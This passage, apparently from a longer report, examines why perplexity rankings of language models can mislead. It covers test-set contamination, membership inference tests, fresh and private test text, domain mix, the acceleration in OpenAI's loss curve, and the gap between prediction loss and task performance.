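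The single-copy result depends on extrapolating from small models. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so one copy made up roughly 0.2% of the smallest model's training text and 0.02% of the largest's, far larger shares than it would make up of a commercial model's training data. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers, accuracy fell back to the near-zero level of uncontaminated models.

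Contamination can make test-set perplexity worsen while a model improves, so a developer who relies on that score alone could reject a better model. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained the models further on MATH's separate training problems, test-set loss rose in models that had been trained on more than ten copies of the test set, because they forgot some of what they had memorized. But loss on altered problems fell in 14 of 17 cases across the range of contamination levels and model sizes.

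### Repetition, size and forgetting

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, inserted benchmark questions with their answers into the training text and compared accuracy on those questions with accuracy on questions they had kept out. They separately varied model size, the number of times the questions were repeated, and the amount of training data. With 7 billion training tokens, four repetitions raised accuracy by 5 percentage points in a model with 124 million parameters and by 20 points in one with 1.6 billion. In a model with 350 million parameters, four repetitions raised accuracy by 11 points and 144 repetitions raised it by 51.

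Training on more fresh text reduced the accuracy gain from having seen test questions. The Chinchilla rule of thumb calls for about 20 training tokens per parameter. In one experiment, after five times that amount of clean text, a small model no longer showed a detectable gain even from questions it had seen 144 times. Many current models are trained on more than ten times the Chinchilla amount, so they may have forgotten much of what they saw early in training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and also found forgetting, but the effect of 144 repetitions remained statistically significant after the same amount of fresh text.

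Tseng and colleagues found no such dilution when they increased training from 15 to 60 billion tokens. The results are probably compatible, since 60 billion tokens is only about twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount for their 1.4-billion-parameter model. Test text that appears late in training, or repeatedly throughout it, is still a problem.

### Why the error doesn't cancel between models

Contamination changes perplexity rankings only if it lowers some models' loss more than others', but scores are often so close that a small difference could be enough. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, score 80 base models by compression rate, which is bits per byte as a percentage of the eight bits in an uncompressed byte. In their July 2026 results, Qwen3.5-35B has an overall rate of 6.24% and Gemma-4-26B 6.26%. By the formula above, and with the same ratio of memorized to clean loss, Gemma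 could close that gap by memorizing about one token in 300. They also cite evidence that inflated benchmark scores need not reorder leaderboards.

There is also little reason to expect that different models have had equal exposure to the test text. A model that finished training in 2026 could have read test text from 2025, while one from 2024 could not. Larger models memorize more from the same number of copies. Filtering also affects exposure. *Gaperon* (2025), on a family of French and English models, reports that some filters meant to select high-quality text increase the share of leaked test questions.

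Most developers don't disclose their training data, so outsiders can't correct for test text a model has already seen. The training data for Olmo 3 is public, and the model's developers had run standard checks for contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues still found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test puzzles from ZebraLogic, a set of logic problems, in one of Olmo 3's post-training datasets. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

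### Searching for overlaps

Someone with access to the training data can search it for runs of $n$ consecutive tokens, called n-grams, that also occur in the test text. GPT-3's developers used runs of 13. For GPT-4, OpenAI looked for matching strings of 50 characters.

The result of an overlap check depends on how long a run of matching tokens it requires. A short run will match stock phrases by chance, while a long one will miss a copy with a few words changed. *HRM-Text* (2026) reports that its one-billion-parameter model got a statistically significant benefit from overlap on DROP, a reading test, when the check used runs of 13 tokens. The benefit was no longer significant with runs of 20.

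Exact matching mostly misses semantic duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published filters on duplicates they had confirmed in Olmo 3's data. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates of problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site, or more than 0.3% of the duplicates of MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Looser search helps. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which also matches words of similar meaning, flagged 36 test items that exact search had not flagged, and manual checks confirmed semantic contamination in some of them.

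Removing the overlaps before training has its own limits. For *Paloma*, a collection of perplexity tests, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) trained comparison models on data from which they had deleted every document that shared a paragraph with the test text. They ignored paragraphs shorter than 13 tokens, which match too often by coincidence. They didn't attempt the removal for code, because code consists almost entirely of short lines that often recur. So the method is weakest on the kind of text that OpenAI uses for its published series. The removal also has to happen before training, so nobody can apply it to a finished model from another company.

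### Low perplexity as a sign of memorization

Without the training data, a tester can only use the model's behaviour to infer whether it was trained on a given passage. Tests for this are called membership inference attacks because they are mainly used in privacy research. The simplest, as *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025) describes it, computes the model's perplexity on the passage and classifies the passage as training data if the perplexity is below a chosen threshold.

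Looking for low loss is a circular way to check whether leaked test text has affected a perplexity score, since perplexity is computed from the loss. A low loss may mean that the model memorized the text or that the text is easy, and a good model has a low loss on plenty of text it has never seen. Tseng and colleagues found this problem with Pythia, a family of public models trained on the Pile. Pythia gave slightly more probability to LibriSpeech sentences that had leaked into the Pile than to other LibriSpeech sentences. But so did simple n-gram models trained on text containing neither group, because the leaked sentences were easier to predict.

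The same confusion made earlier membership tests look good. One popular benchmark treated Wikipedia articles written before 2017 as seen text and articles written since the start of 2023 as unseen. A classifier that only counted words, with no access to any language model, could detect the articles' dates well enough to identify 94.7% of the seen articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the unseen ones.

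Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed this clue in *CheckMIABench* by using Pythia models from partway through training. Because the developers had shuffled the training data, passages from before and after that point differed only in whether the model had seen them. The usual measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a test ranks a random seen passage above a random unseen one, so guessing scores 0.5. Loss alone scored between 0.506 and 0.513 on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with a standard error of about 0.013. None of the other five methods did significantly better than guessing either.

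A stronger test compares the model with others trained on different samples of the same data. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used 128 such reference models, each trained on a random half of the passages. They could then estimate the loss on any passage for models that had trained on it and models that hadn't, which distinguishes memorized text from easy text. Even so, the AUC stayed below 0.7 when the target model trained on its data once, at 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for one with about a billion. Repetition made detection easier, as training a smaller model on half the data twice instead of all of it once raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. Training 128 copies of a frontier model to check a test set would be impractical.

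Contamination can still change a perplexity score even though membership tests detect it poorly. A membership test judges one passage at a time, and passages vary enormously in difficulty. A perplexity score averages over thousands of passages, so a shift too small to detect in any one of them can still move the average, as the 0.02-nat shift in the LibriSpeech experiment did.

### Text newer than the models

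A model can't have memorized text that didn't exist when its training ended. Tan and colleagues therefore collect new fiction, news, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and code for each round of tests. The July 2026 round has 7,000 samples. Ivanov used only text written after the knowledge cutoffs of all the models he compared.

Using recent text doesn't guarantee that a model hasn't seen it, because developers may report a training cutoff vaguely or not at all, and a page with a new date may reproduce old text. The test set also expires, because the next generation of models can train on it. Copyright can make the measurement harder to repeat. Ivanov published his code but not the text he had scraped, and running the code again may not collect identical text, so anyone who wants to repeat the measurement exactly has to ask him for the data.

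The larger difficulty is that new text may be harder for older models even if they memorized nothing, because it contains names, events and software that they could not have learned about. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured the combined effect in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, using text from each month between 2017 and 2023. The table compares two sizes of LLaMA, whose training data came mostly from 2017 to 2020, with gzip, an ordinary compression program with no training data. Lower compression rates are better.

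| Text | Compressor | Rate, 2017–2022 | Rate, 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | LLaMA-7B | 7.42% | 7.75% | +4.5% |
| | LLaMA-65B | 3.57% | 4.67% | +31% |
| | gzip | 37.8% | 37.7% | −0.3% |
| BBC news | LLaMA-7B | 8.13% | 8.53% | +4.9% |
| | LLaMA-65B | 7.24% | 7.99% | +10% |
| | gzip | 36.5% | 37.3% | +2.2% |
| Scientific papers | LLaMA-7B | 9.28% | 9.19% | −1.0% |
| | LLaMA-65B | 8.39% | 8.38% | −0.2% |
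| | gzip | 33.1% | 33.0% | −0.2% |

The larger model seems to have memorized older Wikipedia text, which it compressed to less than half the size that the smaller model managed. It had no such advantage on any other text. Memorization probably still helped it on the 2023 versions, because Li and colleagues followed the same 500 articles throughout, so those versions are revisions of older ones. The news results are harder to interpret because even gzip did worse on the 2023 articles. Part of the change therefore comes from the text itself, and the rest could be due to lost memorization or unfamiliar events.

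A comparison on new text therefore favours models with recent cutoffs. That is fair if the goal is to compare the models' knowledge of the world today, but not if it is to compare how well they learn from text. A model with an older cutoff can still score better. On the July 2026 news in *Uncheatable Eval*, Llama-2-13B, whose pretraining data stops in September 2022, has a compression rate of 7.99% (lower is better), compared with 8.25% for the much newer and larger Qwen3.5-35B.

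### Private test sets

A developer can avoid the expiry problem by testing on text it never publishes. It can then reuse the same text for years, and rivals can't train on it. OpenAI's held-out code is one such test set.

Outsiders have to take the result on trust, because they can't search the training data for the test text or see whether the text is typical. Even an honest developer can make mistakes, as the ZebraLogic case shows. Code is especially likely to leak in pieces, because programmers copy functions between files, and holding out one file doesn't remove the copies in others. A developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its test set to prove that the text hasn't changed since, but that wouldn't prove that the model had never trained on it.

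Private sets also don't help to compare companies if each has its own. An independent evaluator could score every company's model on one secret text, but the evaluator would need access to the base models, or the companies would need access to the text. A company that runs the test on its own machines could keep a copy, making the text unsafe to use on its next model. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), neither of OpenAI's essays on the proposed limits provides for outside checks, while Kaplan's reply for Anthropic raises the idea of evaluators embedded in the laboratories. Such evaluators could settle premise 2 for a private set only if they were allowed to search the training data, which companies guard closely.

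## How the choice of test text changes the ranking

Even when no model has seen the test text, the ranking can depend on what kind of text it is. A test might use news, case law, chat messages or an AI company's source code, and the model that best predicts one may be mediocre at predicting another. Distribution shift means that the test text differs in kind from the text a model learned from, or from the text people will use the model for.

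Distribution shift is easy to confuse with contamination, because either can give a model a low loss that doesn't carry over to other text. Suppose a developer trains a model on a huge number of recipes, and it gets a low loss on a recipe test. If the loss rises when a tester swaps in new recipes of similar difficulty, the model had probably memorized some of the old ones. If the loss stays low on new recipes but is high on legal contracts, the model is better at recipes, and deleting every leaked passage from its training data wouldn't change that. A cookery publisher might reasonably choose this model, but its recipe score shouldn't be treated as a score for text in general.

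### Two models that swap places

When a test contains several kinds of text, the overall loss is an average weighted by each kind's share of the tokens. If kind $d$ has share $w_d$ and the model's loss on it is $L_d$, then

$$L = \sum_d w_d\,L_d$$

In this example with invented losses, models S and T use the same tokenizer, but S's training data contains more code and T's contains more conversation.

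| Test text | Model S: loss (perplexity) | Model T: loss (perplexity) | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 0.80 (2.2) | 1.10 (3.0) | S |
| Conversation only | 2.60 (13.5) | 2.50 (12.2) | T |
| 10% code | 2.42 (11.2) | 2.36 (10.6) | T |
| 25% code | 2.15 (8.6) | 2.15 (8.6) | Tie |
| 50% code | 1.70 (5.5) | 1.80 (6.0) | S |
| 90% code | 0.98 (2.7) | 1.24 (3.5) | S |

S leads by 0.30 nats on code and T leads by 0.10 on conversation, so they tie when code makes up 0.10 ÷ (0.30 + 0.10), or a quarter, of the test. With more code than that, S ranks first. On a test with equal parts of each, S leads by 0.10 nats, and someone who used that result to choose a model for conversation would pick the wrong one.

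If one model predicts every kind of text better than another, it ranks higher no matter how the kinds are weighted. A single average can't show whether this condition holds. In *Uncheatable Eval*, the old Llama-2-13B beat the much larger Qwen3.5-35B on fresh news, so the ranking of these two models may depend on the mix of text.

### Paloma's 546 domains

Magnusson and colleagues built Paloma in 2023 because most researchers reported perplexity on a single held-out collection and assumed the result would hold for other text. Paloma divides 16 sources of English and code into 546 domains, including 100 Reddit forums, 100 programming languages, 167 categories of academic writing, and tweets that earlier researchers had sorted into African-American and White-aligned English.

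To isolate the effect of training data, "Paloma: A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit" compares six models of one billion parameters, each trained on a different public corpus, with about 150 billion tokens each and the same tokenizer and settings. Models trained only on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, predicted text from many domains unusually badly, and in some domains their perplexity didn't improve consistently during training. These models are tiny by current standards, and frontier developers train on far more varied text, so the size of the gaps is mainly of historical interest.

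The most extreme result came from academic papers, where the same model had a perplexity of 391,171 on the papers in one corpus and 14 on an overlapping set in another. Guessing uniformly over the model's vocabulary would give a perplexity of only about 50,000, so the model did much worse than guessing on the first set. The likely cause is formatting, since one corpus keeps papers in LaTeX, with its backslashes and braces, and the other has plain text. "Academic papers" is therefore too vague a description of a test set. Magnusson and colleagues warn that differences between domains can come from text processing rather than from the writing itself.

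A result like this also shows why testers average losses instead of perplexities. If the badly predicted papers made up 1% of a test and the others made up the rest, the average loss would rise from 2.64 to 2.74 nats, and the perplexity calculated from that average would rise from 14 to 15.5. Averaging the perplexities directly would give over 3,900.

Magnusson and colleagues also found that a small number of very common strings account for most of the loss. A rare word adds more loss each time it occurs, as in the "kettle" example, where one rare word made up half the total. But a comma or "the" occurs so often that its small losses add up to more. An average over medical text therefore largely measures how well the model predicts the ordinary English between the medical terms. Two models could differ substantially on drug names and have nearly the same score.

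Adding parameters or training tokens improved predictions in nearly all the domains. So the choice of test text matters less when a developer compares a small and a large model trained on the same data than when the training data differ, as they usually do when the models come from different companies.

Benchmark designers also have to decide which text to leave out of the average. Paloma includes forums known for hate speech, because researchers want to know what models have absorbed, but Magnusson and colleagues excluded those forums from their main average. A lower loss on that text isn't obviously an improvement.

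### Better models or more similar data

The same difficulty affects comparisons over time. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure how much of the progress from 2019 to 2025 came from better training text and how much from better model design. They chose a published model recipe and a public corpus to represent each year, then trained small models with different combinations of recipe and corpus. They considered it obvious that loss on a fixed text couldn't be used to compare models trained on different datasets. The 2019 corpus, for instance, contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, so a test made of similar pages would have favoured models trained on it.

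Patel and Han used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of perplexity, accepting a noisier measure. At their largest computing budget, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. They think careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from almost everything.

Loss on a fixed text can identify the best predictor of that text, but not the best training corpus. A corpus can lower the loss either because the model learns more from it or because it resembles the test text. If data accounts for much of the progress in pretraining, a fall in loss from one generation of models to the next will usually reflect both effects.

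Language changes over time, so the date of a test text can also affect the ranking. That probably explains part of LLaMA's trouble with news from 2023. Code changes too, as programmers adopt new libraries and drop old ones. If most of the code in OpenAI's test dates from 2025 or 2026, GPT-3.5 had to predict calls to software that didn't exist when its training ended, and some of the improvement in later models reflects only newer training data. If the code dates from 2022, recent models have less of an advantage, though they can still learn about old software from text that remains online.

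### Encyclopedia text and financial questions

Wikipedia articles are a common choice of test text, and engineers often use them to check compressed models. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) examined how well this check works for finance. They compressed Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, in six ways. Four were forms of quantization, which stores the numbers in a network with fewer bits, and two were forms of pruning, which sets many parameters to zero. They then measured perplexity on WikiText, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, and scores on ten financial tasks.

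On classification tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is good news for a company, perplexity put the compressed models in the right order. A lower perplexity meant a smaller average drop in score. (The average leaves out a task on predicting share prices, where every model was close to guessing.)

Perplexity did not correctly rank the compression methods on numerical questions, which require a model to find figures in a financial report and calculate with them. GPTQ, a quantization method, had better WikiText perplexity than AWQ, another quantization method, but did worse on every numerical task. Wanda, a pruning method, largely destroyed the model's ability to answer numerical questions but preserved much more of its ability to classify, and a single perplexity score can't show that difference.

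The test text may have favoured GPTQ. Both GPTQ and AWQ use a small sample of text to guide the compression, and here the sample and the held-out test text both came from WikiText. GPTQ uses the sample to decide how to round the network's parameters, while AWQ uses it only to set scaling factors, so GPTQ had more opportunity to fit encyclopedia prose. Ye and colleagues suggest that rebuilding a network around generic text may preserve the understanding needed for classification better than the processing needed for calculation, but they add that comparing two different methods can't establish this.

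A cleaner experiment changed only the sample. For the two pruning methods, replacing WikiText with other web text produced a mix of small gains and losses. Replacing it with about the same amount of text from financial tasks recovered a large part of the lost performance. The financial sample also consisted of questions laid out like those in the tests, so the gain doesn't come from financial vocabulary alone.

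These results show that a perplexity ranking on general text can be right for one use of a model and wrong for another within the same industry. They don't show that perplexity on financial reports would have ranked the methods correctly. Predicting a report's text is a different task from calculating from it, so the error may come from premise 4 as much as from premise 3.

### The bend in OpenAI's curve

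OpenAI tests every model in its published series on the same code, so a change of test text can't explain the sudden improvement. In the fit by Cotra and colleagues, perplexity began falling about seven times as fast in February 2026. That fit leaves out OpenAI's unreleased internal model, and the steeper line covers less than ten months. METR now puts the acceleration at about four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article.

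METR would expect faster improvement in pretraining to appear in broader measures of ability too, because loss probably reflects intelligence at least in part. But neither METR's own index nor the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, shows a matching speedup. Techkoll reports that three METR researchers offered a hypothesis to explain this on 5 December. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for instance to reason at length before answering. In their account, progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss barely changes, and the balance between this progress and pretraining progress has varied across OpenAI's models.

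The choice of test text could also explain some of the mismatch. If the loss fell faster on code than on other text, an index covering many subjects might not bend as sharply.

In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, the pseudonymous gw (2026) argues for a third explanation that depends on neither of these, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. OpenAI's president described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and the curve bends at about that time. On this view, the company applied its accumulated research and then used computing power it had been unable to exploit before. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely right, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out. If it is right, part of the steep stretch of the curve is OpenAI catching up, and extending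 the line far into the future would be a mistake.

In line with this account, Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5, an unusually large model for its time, scored about the same as the later GPT-5.5. A large enough model could therefore reach a lower loss well before the bend.

METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. The change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. A similar change at a second company, measured on different text, makes it less likely that the bend in OpenAI's curve is only a quirk of its test code.

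Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against the computing power used in training. The plot would help test gw's account by showing how much of the fall in loss came from larger training runs. It wouldn't separate the effects of better training methods from those of a change in the training text.

### Does a code test favour recent models?

Toby Ord's objection, as Ivanov summarises it, is that OpenAI measures perplexity on code, and recent models train with more emphasis on code. This could distort a trend. If one company released Model T and then Model S, its loss on code would fall by 0.30 nats, more than OpenAI's entire fall from 0.99 to 0.76, while its predictions of conversation would become slightly worse. Raschka, who welcomes OpenAI's chart, names the share of code in the training mix as one of the unglamorous choices that may still bring gains in pretraining.

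In a study of open-weight models, Ivanov computed perplexity on three mixes of text, each made from three datasets: web text, code, and miscellaneous material. He tested the base models behind 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and their scores on the three mixes correlated strongly. Scores on individual datasets also correlated, but not always as strongly. His main result, an estimate of how fast models improve when perplexity stays the same, hardly depended on the mix. He concludes that the emphasis on code "doesn't matter much".

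This is good evidence that his own estimate doesn't depend on the choice of mix, but weaker evidence about the shape of OpenAI's curve. His models range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and differences in size alone can produce a high correlation, as they did for the unigram-normalized loss. He also studied open-weight models over 18 months, while Ord's objection concerns OpenAI's choices over four years.

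Even a very high correlation would allow the distortion that Ord describes. Here are five successive models with invented losses:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on web text | 2.00 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 1.94 | 1.92 |
| Loss on code | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

The correlation between the rows is 0.93, mostly because both losses fall from left to right. But the loss on code falls seven times as fast after model 3 as before, while the loss on web text doesn't fall any faster. To answer Ord, someone would need to compare the slopes on different texts before and after the bend.

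OpenAI could score the same 13 base models on several other fixed texts, such as fiction, medical reports and conversation. If the loss on all these texts also began to fall much faster in early 2026, a greater emphasis on code would be a poor explanation for the change.

Whether an improvement is confined to code matters more for some uses of the score than for others. Pachocki worries about models that can carry out AI research, and an AI company's internal code is close to that work, so an improvement confined to code would still be relevant to a limit meant to address that danger. A hospital choosing a model to summarise patients' records would learn very little from such an improvement.

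## Why predicting text better need not mean doing tasks better

A hospital could deal with the problems described so far by scoring every model in bits per byte on its own recent patient records, which no developer has seen. This would identify the model that best predicts those records, but the hospital wants summaries, and that model may still leave a drug allergy out of a summary. Premise 4 is that better prediction means better task performance. It is simplest to test on base models, because they have been trained only to predict text.

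### Evidence that lower loss goes with higher scores

Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, studied six sizes of OPT, a family of open models from Meta with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. At many points during training, they measured each model's perplexity on held-out text and its average accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large test collection. When they plotted accuracy against perplexity, the curves for different sizes largely overlapped, so a small model and a large one with the same perplexity did about equally well. When they plotted accuracy against training compute or the number of training tokens, the curves for different sizes separated.

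All the OPT models share a tokenizer and training data, and the held-out text came from the same collection. Xia and colleagues warn that the relationship between perplexity and task scores could be less clear among models with different data or designs. They also averaged over all 74 tasks, and scores on single tasks fluctuated a lot. Each test took the option the model gave the highest probability, adjusted for length, as its answer, which is very close to next-token prediction.

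Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for the same link across models from different companies in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. They scored 31 public base models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics, and measured bits per character on recent web pages, GitHub code and mathematics papers to match those three areas. The correlation between average score and average bits per character was −0.93, and a straight line predicted the average scores with a typical error of 3.1 percentage points.

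This is the strongest evidence for premise 4, but it depends on careful preparation. Huang and colleagues measured bits per character because the models had different tokenizers, and they gave every model the same 1,900 tokens of context. They left out of the mathematics fit the Qwen models, which showed signs of having trained on benchmark questions. The correlation was much weaker when they compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. Even for MMLU, the long multiple-choice exam, the correlation was −0.89 with web pages and −0.93 with textbooks. So −0.93 is roughly what a tester can expect after taking care of premises 1 to 3.

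A later study of coding models, *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025), used more programming languages and tasks and found a logarithmic relationship rather than a linear one. That changes how much improvement to expect from a given drop in bits per character, but not the predicted order of the models, because the curve still slopes the same way throughout.

At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, asked whether a developer needs the loss at all to forecast task scores. They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments and tested them on twelve benchmarks. With the design, the data mix and the number of training tokens per parameter all fixed, accuracy $Q$ followed a simple law in the training compute $C$:

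$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

The constants $A$ and $\alpha$ differ between benchmarks, and for multiple-choice tests $Q$ is rescaled so that guessing scores zero. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law to smaller training runs and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by 1.5 percentage points on average. Predicting log loss first and then converting it into accuracy gave errors of 4.4 or 4.7 points, depending on the conversion, because the errors of the two steps compounded.

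Loss still tracked accuracy closely within Krajewski and colleagues' models. Curves predicting accuracy from loss had an $R^2$ above 0.95, meaning they accounted for more than 95% of the variation in accuracy. But the training data had to suit the task. When the researchers trained a second set of models only on C4, a public collection of web pages, accuracy on the code and mathematics benchmarks was no better than chance. More training on C4 makes a model better at predicting web pages, but it hadn't taught these models to program.

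### Confidence can outweigh accuracy

On a yes-or-no question, the loss depends on how much probability the model gave to the correct answer. Accuracy depends only on whether that probability was above one half. Here are two models answering the same ten questions:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 9 | 8 |
| Probability of the correct answer when right | 0.55 | 0.99 |
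| Probability of the correct answer when wrong | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Loss (nats) | 0.618 | 0.330 |
| Perplexity | 1.86 | 1.39 |

Suppose two models each answer ten two-choice questions by picking the more probable answer. Model C gives the correct answer a probability of 0.55 on nine questions and 0.45 on the other, so its average loss is $-(9\ln 0.55 + \ln 0.45)/10 \approx 0.62$. Model D gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 on eight questions and 0.2 on the other two, so its average loss is $-(8\ln 0.99 + 2\ln 0.2)/10 \approx 0.33$. Model D has a much lower perplexity but gets two questions wrong, while model C gets one wrong.

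Model C's only weakness is that it assigns too little probability to its answers. If it gave each one a probability of 0.9, its answers would stay the same and its loss would fall to 0.325, slightly below model D's. The low probabilities matter to someone placing bets, since the size of a good bet depends on the probability, but not to someone who only wants answers.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, work out the exchange rate between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model always gives its preferred answer the same probability $c$ and is right on a share $a$ of the questions. Its loss is

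$$L = -a\ln c-(1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

Now suppose another model has a different confidence $c'$. Setting its loss equal to $L$ and solving for its accuracy gives the break-even point:

$$a' = \frac{L+\ln(1-c')}{\ln(1-c')-\ln c'}$$

In the table, this gives a loss of 0.551 nats for a model that is right 90% of the time with a confidence of 0.60.

| Confidence of the other model | Accuracy at which it has the same perplexity |
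|---|---|
| 0.60 | 90.0% |
| 0.80 | 76.3% |
| 0.90 | 79.7% |
| 0.99 | 88.2% |
| 0.999 | 92.0% |

A model with a confidence of 0.80 could get 77% of the questions right and still have a better perplexity than the original, which gets 90% right. A model that gets 91% right with a confidence of 0.999 would have a worse perplexity than the original, despite being more accurate, because each mistake adds 6.9 nats to its total loss.

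Veličković and colleagues also prove a general result about transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. They consider the task of copying a string of zeros and ones. An earlier theorem says that if two long inputs differ in a small enough fraction of their symbols and end with the same one, a transformer's output probabilities for them will be almost identical. (The theorem covers models that generate text from left to right and meet a technical condition on how they encode positions, which most do.)

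A model that can copy a string of zeros of any length will fail if the string is long enough and its last zero is changed to a one. The change barely affects the model's probabilities, so the model still outputs a zero at the end. But only one symbol is wrong, so the average loss barely rises. If that symbol adds 20 nats to the total loss on a string of 10,000 symbols, the average rises by 0.002 nats. More precisely, suppose the model gives every correct symbol of the original string a probability of at least $1-\gamma$. Then for any $\epsilon > 0$ and any sufficiently large $N$, there is a string of $N$ symbols that the model copies wrongly with an average loss below $-\ln(1-\gamma)+\epsilon$. If the model is certain about the original string, the average loss on the failed copies approaches zero as $N$ grows.

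The proof assumes that the model always outputs its most probable symbol. A similar result holds when software samples the output at random, provided a random error is unlikely anywhere in the string. Veličković and colleagues saw the predicted pattern in a small transformer they trained to copy. They also saw it, with more noise, in Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google.

The theorem shows that such failures must exist, but not how often they occur in ordinary use. To measure how often choosing by perplexity gives the wrong model, Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones, and saved a snapshot every 100 training steps. On new strings of the lengths it had trained on (up to 16 symbols), log-perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so choosing the snapshot with the lowest perplexity would have worked well. On strings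 of 128 symbols, the correlation was positive. The most accurate snapshot had one of the worst perplexities and was also one of the most confident. This is one small model on an artificial task, but it suggests that confident errors are a bigger problem when the test data differ from the training data.

### Averages hide the tokens that decide a task

A model can fail a task by mispredicting a few tokens that barely affect its average loss. Suppose a model reads a 50,000-token contract followed by a question about a clause near the beginning, and the correct answer is five tokens long. One model gives each of those tokens a probability of 0.9 and another gives each 0.01. Their total losses on the answer differ by 22.5 nats, but averaged over the whole text, the difference is only 0.00045 nats per token. The model that can't find the clause could easily make up that difference by predicting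 legal boilerplate a little better.

Veličković and colleagues cite experiments in which low perplexity did not guarantee success at a task. In one, models kept a low perplexity even when they had no access to the information they needed. In others, models predicted a document well but failed to retrieve facts from the middle of it.

The most controlled evidence comes from *Cracks in the Foundation* (Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained 26 models of seven to eight billion parameters on the same data with the same tokenizer, then trained each one further on longer texts. The models differed mainly in four design choices that affect attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier tokens. One was whether some layers could attend only to nearby text. The finished models scored between 29.9 and 56.4 on HELMET, a set of long-document tasks, with inputs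 of about 32,000 tokens.

The loss reflected hardly any of this difference. The table shows how much of the variation in HELMET scores each measure accounted for.

| Measure | $R^2$ with long-document score |
|---|---|
| Loss at the end of pretraining | 0.29 |
| Loss at the end of the long-text training | 0.06 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text, the best of 11 samples | 0.39 |
| Perplexity on academic text and code | 0.01 to 0.20 |
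| Average of 16 ordinary benchmarks | 0.17 |
| Number of unfavourable design choices | 0.67 |

Counting how many of the four choices a model had made was a better guide than any perplexity score. The problem isn't unique to perplexity, since ordinary benchmarks did no better. Before the long-text training, the models were nearly tied on every test, but they differed in an ability that those tests didn't require. Bertsch and colleagues stopped pretraining early, at 140 billion tokens, but the differences among the three designs they checked remained when they extended the long-text training from 10 to 50 billion tokens.

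One way to make perplexity a better guide to task performance is to average over fewer tokens. LongPPL, which Fang and colleagues proposed in 2025, scores a text with and without its distant context and focuses on the tokens where that context helps. Bertsch and colleagues found that LongPPL closely tracked scores on HELMET and another long-document test. Because LongPPL is still a kind of perplexity, this finding suggests that at least part of the mismatch between perplexity and task performance comes from averaging over the wrong tokens.

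LongPPL, a version of perplexity that scores just the tokens that depend on distant context, works only for the kind of task it was built for. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) used Gemma 3 4B to compare measures for judging different styles of written-out reasoning. Two versions of LongPPL had rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. The reasoning texts were short, so few tokens depended on distant context. A tester has to know what a task demands to choose the right tokens to score.

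Distant text helps a model predict many tokens. In *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024), doubling the context usually made more than 40% of tokens easier to predict and a smaller share harder. Lower perplexity on long documents can therefore come from many small gains on ordinary words, which are weak evidence that a model can look up a particular clause.

How developers adapt a model to longer texts may add to the problem. Many models encode the distance between two tokens as an angle that grows with the distance. To handle texts eight times as long, developers commonly divide all the angles by eight. A distance of 800 tokens is then encoded as 100 was before, but neighbouring positions become eight times harder to tell apart. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie, 2026) argues that this suits ordinary language, where the links between words in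 a long text roughly resemble a stretched version of those in a short one. It can fail on tasks where the relevant distances stay the same regardless of text length. A model adapted this way could thus do well on perplexity, which averages over ordinary language, but poorly on a task that needs exact positions.

### Format, decision and rendering

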